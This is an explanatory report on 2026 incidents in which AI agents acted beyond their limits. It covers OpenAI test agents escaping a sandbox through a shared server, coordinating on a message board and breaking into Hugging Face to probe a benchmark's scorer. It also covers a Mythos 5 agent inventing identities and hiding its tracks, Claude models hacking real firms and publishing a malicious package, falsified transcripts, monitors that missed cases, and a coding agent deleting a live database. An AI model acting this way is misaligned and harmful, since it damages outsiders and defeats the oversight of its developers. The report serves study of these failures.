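Although the agents were free to act alone, people started most of their actions. The agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work independently, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could carry out well-defined parts of a job but could not reliably tell when a job was beyond them. More persistent models would ask for less help, giving people fewer chances to notice mistakes.

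### When a model suspects a test

All these measurements are less trustworthy if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never crosses a limit in those, but crosses one in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. The tests would show a rate of 1%, while the rate in real work would be 5%.

In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 might help with harmful misuse more often in realistic conditions than its tests suggested. Anthropic also said that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious with a real criminal.

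Researchers can count how often a model writes that it might be in a test, but a model can also detect a test without saying so. When Anthropic altered Opus 4.6's internal activity to suppress such suspicions, the model mentioned them less, but signs of unstated awareness changed little. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so the two models may behave differently in real use even where their scores are similar.

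*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated this awareness in Opus 4.8 as well. It adds that the models grading the tests come largely from the same family as the model being tested. If the graders share its assumptions, their favorable grades are weak evidence that it behaved well. The critique argues that Anthropic states some of its conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

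A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, but it may also be less careful because it thinks that nothing it does is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. Because the tests were in fact connected to the internet, the models broke into real systems. A test can therefore make a model's behavior look better or worse than it would be in ordinary work.

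Records of real work largely avoid this problem, which makes the low rates for Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra inside their own companies more valuable as evidence. Real work can also expose failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that staff had begun to use on a limited scale. It failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole run. It then let some staff use the model again.

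## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out an attack like this. It is also the best documented, because two long accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the security failures and the training behind them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), produced on behalf of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines what the agents did and wrote.

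### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a hidden string that proves the agent got in. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block hacking.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads software packages and stores copies. The agents all shared one installation of Artifactory, which was connected to the internet, and they used it to get online and to communicate with each other.

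About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never meant to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, but its usual safeguards were reduced for these agents.

### Warning signs from May to early July

The trouble began in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note on Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to reach the internet.

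A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time, but the managers who later handled the first security incident never learned how significant the messages were. OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that models in training built this board without the excuse of a hacking test, and that OpenAI then trained them on that basis.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised there was no need to stop the run. The run continued until the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July.

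This time the responders found that agents had taken over the server. They rebuilt it, removed a login that all the agents had shared, and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

### The attack

The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it again less than two days later, just after midnight on 8 July. That evening, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for help on Artifactory, using a method that the repair had not blocked. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there.

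OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had used the new board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some took charge of others, including one coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments.

On 9 July, agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. The next day, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose some of the company's own credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of those servers.

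Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in, bringing the total to about 700. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to having administrator or similar powers across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the live servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered achieved nothing. But agents can try again so quickly after a failure that a low success rate matters much less than it would for a human intruder.

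The attack weakened before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including some of the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended these runs, but they do not know what. The remaining agents kept collecting credentials and source code until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

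### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort real warnings from routine ones. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but Hugging Face did not know which model the system used. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, instead.

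On 17 July, while its agents were still active, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, the agents gained administrator control of a group of servers in OpenAI's research network, and an alert about unusual use of credentials finally led staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

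OpenAI therefore took eight days after the first command ran on a Hugging Face server to notice anything that led it to the attack. It had also let the run continue after an alert two weeks before the intrusion. A week after the announcement, OpenAI was still reviewing other activity and had found nothing else as severe.

### What the agents reached and what they left unharmed

The agents gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server. They copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also took some private data, including a 731-megabyte file of material from another hacking benchmark. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face identified five affected customer datasets, but warns that this number covers only customer content and understates how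 far the agents got.

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. The agents proposed a change to one of the company's private programs, but the change never reached live software. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products, and Modal says its platform remained secure.

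This was moderate harm on the scale from minor to mass. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and nobody can undo the copying of private data. It also came close to being worse. One agent noted in its reasoning that a key it held could restart or delete Hugging Face's running servers. It left them alone because it decided that interfering with them would be unethical and outside its task, although it went on using stolen credentials. No technical barrier seems to have prevented it from deleting them. But doing so would not have helped the agents with their tasks, so the episode is only weak evidence of how they would have behaved if it had.

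### Why it happened

The most direct cause was a set of tasks that the agents could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Some of the unsolved tasks may be possible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into by the intended route. This was not deliberate, as it is often hard to tell whether a flaw in a program is enough to let an attacker in.

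The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than any customer's agent can. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the message board, as Bouke's model of repeated attempts would predict.

Training had made such attempts more likely. OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that some had earned rewards by doing so. Unauthorised communication was about as common at the end of the run as at the start, but its most serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks this habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

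Once the agents were in contact, they influenced one another. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. When another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as permission and went ahead.

The shared login also contributed, but more to the earlier events than to the attack itself. It let agents write to the same place in May, and they used it in June to become administrators. By July the responders had removed it, and agents found a way to post without any login.

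Finally, several safeguards were missing. The models ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also had software that searches models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from the incident. A security tool did raise an alert on 27 June, but nobody stopped the run.

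### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not study how training had shaped the agents, whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, or the later attack on OpenAI's own servers. They could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

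The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free computing worth about $400,000 for the analysis and could remove non-public information from their report. They write that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The amount of material was an even bigger problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each a full record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and most were far too long for a person to read. So they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when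 it used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators saw no sign that their analysis agents were lying, but could not rule it out.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified records of commands in at least 7% of them. All the falsified records that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful forgeries would have been harder to spot.

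The findings about what the agents did are much firmer than those about their motives, which rely on an AI model's interpretation of what other AI models wrote. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, which is good evidence that their transcripts covered most of the activity on the board. Hugging Face also separately reconstructed the intrusion from logs it recovered.

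### Stealing answers or learning about the scorer

In its announcement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face also believed the agents meant to steal the solutions instead of solving the challenge, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

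Wijk and colleagues find that most agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate.

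The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
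| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of someone else's attempt could both contain a solution and show how the scorer had treated it.

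Their account still explains more, because agents that only wanted the right flag already had it and had no reason to attack anyone. In its August account, OpenAI also gives the scorer a large role, so the two sides now differ mainly in emphasis. The difference affects the remedy, however. Keeping the answers out of reach would remove one motive, but agents that want to disguise a cheat would still have a reason to break in.

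The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag, and the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

On either reading, the agents were trying to get a test result, and neither investigation found that they had set out to damage Hugging Face. But their aims drifted. Many worked on projects that didn't clearly benefit their own task, and some knowingly risked failing it to gather information for the others. A few lines of instructions about an agent's own task may therefore poorly predict what it will do once it is in contact with hundreds of other agents.

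### Evidence for the quality-control view

Much of what went wrong came from ordinary engineering mistakes. OpenAI set tasks that nobody could complete and gave the agents no good way to report the problem. It relied on one server to separate thousands of skilled hacking agents from the internet. It had the information it needed to stop the run in June, but the people who had noticed the message board and the people who led the July response did not connect what they knew.

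OpenAI's strongest evidence on this side is its finding that ChatGPT's software and standing instructions can cut a model's attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. Preliminary experiments with Codex gave a similar result. A customer giving a Codex agent an ordinary coding job is in a very different situation from a researcher telling an unfiltered model to hack something.

However, even a large proportional reduction can leave many failures. Cutting GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% violation rate in OpenAI's later test by a factor of 100 would leave violations in about one run in 200, so 20,000 runs would still produce about 100. In July, only one agent had to find the Hugging Face credentials before hundreds of others could use them. But if so few agents had broken the rules, a message board might never have formed, and the automatic reviewer might have stopped some of the agents that broke them.

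### Evidence for the growing-risk view

Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their limits. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, and another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched for this awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they cannot say how common it was overall. They found it often in that sample, and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

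This awareness seldom changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and one wrote that breaking into Hugging Face's servers was "clearly unethical". Others were inconsistent about what they would allow. When an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another forbade it as social engineering, although the group was already using a hijacked application and stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to what was going on, but none did.

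The agents also found previously unknown flaws in both Artifactory and Hugging Face's software. Willison notes that JFrog's release notes for the fixed version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities, though OpenAI may have found some of these in its own search after the intrusion. Installing every available update would not have contained the agents, because some of the flaws they used had no fix yet. Stronger isolation might have worked, since a sandbox with no path to a connected server leaves an agent much less to attack.

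OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, but the agents were back on the internet within two days. On 13 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was still going on, they used a different flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory again. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. A supporter of the quality-control view could reply that the repair dealt with one route and did not change the impossible tasks or the training, so it was not a fair test of whether a proper fix would last.

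In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus expects more incidents like this, because nothing guarantees that future models won't also find unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test based on the intrusion is encouraging, but the model attacked third parties in AISI's simulated jobs, which is a reason to take his warning seriously.

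## Other tests and training runs that reached outside systems

Within two months of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, the UK's AISI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all acknowledged that agents in tests had acted against real outsiders, and OpenAI was finding more cases of its own. In most of these tests, someone had left an internet connection open or had opened one on purpose, so the agents did not have to break out. The cases therefore help to show how much of the behavior was due to badly arranged tests and how much to the agents themselves.

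### The British test

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July.

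AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs, to compare the ranges. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

The most serious actions came from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code.

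The maintainer caught the malicious code and rejected it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss, though GitHub had to help clean up what the agent left behind. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

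The published counts imply these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A gap this large between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) says one of Sol's two actions used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore amount to only a few separate failures, and 21% is a poor estimate of how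 often the model would misbehave in a fresh test. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 21% of independent runs would still get through nine without incident about one time in eight.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it did not explain what they could use the internet for. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told this.

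AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The agent might have invented identities and covered its tracks even if it thought the maintainers were simulated characters, so its deception does not settle the question. The incident does show that a model can run a sustained campaign of deception that nobody asked for, which AISI had not seen directed at real people before.

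### One testing company and four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. That is about one run in 23,500, compared with one in 12 in AISI's test. The rates are hard to compare because AISI gave every agent an internet connection, while many of Anthropic's runs may not have had a working one.

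In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training runs, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved the internet. Anthropic found nothing else as severe.

All seven runs used test environments built by Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. But the environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

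In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 could not easily reach the fictional target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It also deleted some records. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never caused it to stop.

Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. Registering required an email address. The model tried to get a phone number so that it could open an email account, but it could not find the money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside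 machines. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of the machines leaked its owner's credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't. This may be the episode Bouke describes, in which an early Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up.

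Models from three other developers did much the same in Irregular's tests. One of OpenAI's models attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw in an outside service (Riley Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

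| Whose models | How the agents got online | Known consequences for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, tested by AISI | AISI allowed it | Fake accounts and malicious code to remove, but no known harm |
| Anthropic, in Irregular's tests | A connection left open by mistake | Break-ins at several organisations, with data and credentials taken and some records deleted |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | The same mistake | A break-in at one website, with no known effect beyond its own data |
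| Meta, in Irregular's tests | The same mistake | A break-in at one outside service |
| Google, in Irregular's tests | The same mistake | Break-ins at three companies |
| OpenAI, in the Hugging Face intrusion | Agents broke through a barrier | Private data and credentials copied, and servers to rebuild |

News reports did not always distinguish between agents using an open connection and agents breaking through a barrier. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) described models that had "escaped", but on Anthropic's account the connection was already open. *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, a National Public Radio story from BTPM, reports that OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's did not need one. The open connection explains only how Anthropic's agents left the test. To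 get into real companies' systems, they still had to use basic techniques such as guessing passwords, using credentials that were not theirs or exploiting software flaws.

Irregular's involvement in so many of the cases also limits what they prove. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's four cases expose a problem in the supply chain for tests and should not count as four independent failures. The four developers' disclosures also trace back to one arrangement that went wrong repeatedly, so they should not count as four separate warnings. Sabin cites an unnamed source who says that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. The cases are a small example of the connected losses that worry insurers, except that the companies shared a supplier rather than a model.

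Detection was poor. Anthropic noticed its cases only when it went looking for them, and by then the oldest was about seven months old. It contacted two of the first three victims within days, and neither had detected the intrusion. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins about four months after they happened and more than seven weeks after Irregular had notified the companies concerned. AISI did much better, detecting the problem within three days through its own monitoring, although that monitoring was not designed to watch the test.

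### OpenAI's search of its own records

OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity involves about 50 petabytes of data. By 1 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. That figure covers only notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, so it excludes anything OpenAI has found in the ten weeks since.

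The organizations that OpenAI notified were not necessarily hacked. OpenAI says that in some cases its models used internet access in unintended ways or lacked restrictions they should have had. Four Australian government bodies received notices, Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. In at least one Australian case, agents breached a government website, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Agents also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. The leaked images clearly harmed people who had nothing to do with a test. OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe incident it has found.

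California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and disclosed only 27 of those cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The 80 cases do not conflict with the 100 notices, because one loss of control can affect many organisations or none. The suit also alleges that agents entered a foreign government's databases containing health information. These are one side's claims, but if the agents copied patients' records, nobody could undo that.

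The suit alleges that an agent running on an internal model escaped during a training session on 20 September. By then OpenAI had had two months to respond to the Hugging Face intrusion, and had been adding controls to prevent such problems or catch them early. If the allegation is accurate, those controls had not ended this kind of failure by late September, which counts against the quality-control view.

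Some of the activity did little damage but still took up other people's time. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and that when its moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The outside researchers who revealed the episode noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. They inferred that the company's staff had learned of the activity and shut the agents down.

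OpenAI had not disclosed it. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically treated misalignment mostly as a research question, to write up in papers, and that this changed in 2026 because misalignment had begun to have "new types of real-world impact". A count of disclosed incidents therefore depends partly on how companies classify them, and some of the rise in 2026 may come from companies reporting as incidents behaviour that they would once have put in a research paper.

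### What "tens of thousands" covers

The largest reported figure comes from Mills's 26 September article for Axios. Unnamed sources told her that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

The category is broad. It includes hijacking a website and escaping a sandbox, but also setting up a message board, bypassing a guardrail, trying to avoid a monitor, and "self-prompting". It covers incidents in the real world and in internal tests, and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make a model misbehave to find weaknesses before release. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

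A modest failure rate in testing can produce a total of this size. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, though Anthropic had made escape the only way to solve the task. A million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents, even if none harmed anyone outside the company. Mills's sources say that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

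The figure therefore doesn't count attacks, let alone harms. It could also miss many cases, since the sources expected the total to grow well beyond tens of thousands as the investigations went on. It is mainly useful as evidence about control, because it shows that agents do things their developers don't want often enough that the developers need software to find all the cases. The notices to more than 100 organisations and the named break-ins are much better evidence of actual consequences.

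### How serious the cases were

On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology rated the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's first three incidents and the British test at level 2 on its scale of warnings about loss of control, which runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). It chose level 2 because the agents' actions had moved from test environments to live ones and because all three sets of cases showed the same warning sign, agents acquiring resources without authorisation.

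The first reason is debatable. The institute writes that the behaviour appeared in deployment and not only in testing, but in every case the agent was still being tested and only its targets were live. A reader who thinks level 2 requires misbehaviour by an agent doing ordinary work could reasonably put these cases at level 1. The institute argues that a real company's data was still stolen, even if the agent was being tested at the time.

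It found the British case the most concerning because several warning signs appeared together and the agent tried to manipulate people, although the agents did more actual damage in the other two cases. This ranking makes sense on a scale that measures warning signs. On a scale of harm, the British case ranks near the bottom, and Anthropic's cases are probably moderate at most. No harm confirmed so far in any of these tests amounts to serious damage, meaning a major or mass loss.

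The grading also came before much of the evidence. The institute asked whether it was a coincidence that all the cases came from two developers, but Meta's case had become public only the day before, and Google's became public six weeks later. Irregular had a role in both, so they are weak evidence that models everywhere had crossed some threshold of skill.

### What misconfiguration leaves unexplained

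Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and the same is very likely true of the other cases at Irregular. Irregular says it has fixed the problem. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told National Public Radio that such incidents are preventable. A company could, for example, have the agent look for holes in its sandbox before the test begins and a second AI system watch what it does.

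But the same mistake had different results with different models. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and carried on, while Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped. Anthropic took the research model's stopping as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. When it then replayed that run from various points, the model continued its attack in most of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

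Anthropic also withdrew a more important claim. In July, it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

The main evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions during the PyPI run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

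A second experiment tested whether the belief mattered. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to the malicious package, and added clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the clues, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain those actions. The model gave up its original route to publishing the package only when it received an explicit message that the server was live on the public internet.

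The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start might have little effect by the end. The problem may be less severe than these replays suggest, because they begin partway through a run that has already gone wrong.

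In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5. A 30% rate is still high, and it is unclear how well the result carries over to real systems. In a closely related replica of the PyPI run, the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

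Some of the remaining misbehavior may come from misconfigured training tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 tasks whose flaws let it cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Several of Anthropic's public models, and the same model before this training, misbehaved less. Flawed tasks are also common in ordinary training. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking and broken instructions.

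A broken training task is a quality-control problem, but fixing the task does not remove a habit the model has already learned from it. Anthropic had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training earlier in the year for this reason. Bad tasks also do not explain every problem. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common as training went on.

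Anthropic tested whether its current defences would have caught the three main incidents. The filters in its Claude Fable 5 product would have blocked all three, and its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the PyPI case because it accepted the model's written argument that the internet was simulated.

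## Cases of damage in ordinary use

In most of those tests, researchers had told the agents to hack something. The agents in the following cases had ordinary tasks, such as fixing code or correcting page numbers, and nobody was attacking them. Most of the damage was to their own users' data, but one agent harmed a man who had never used it.

### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

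The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane did not know it could also delete data. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

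The volume held live data, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so both disappeared. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. eDiscovery Today's *Claude AI Agent Deletes* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by Monday, as Crane confirmed. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps emergency copies of its customers' data at another site, and that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable.

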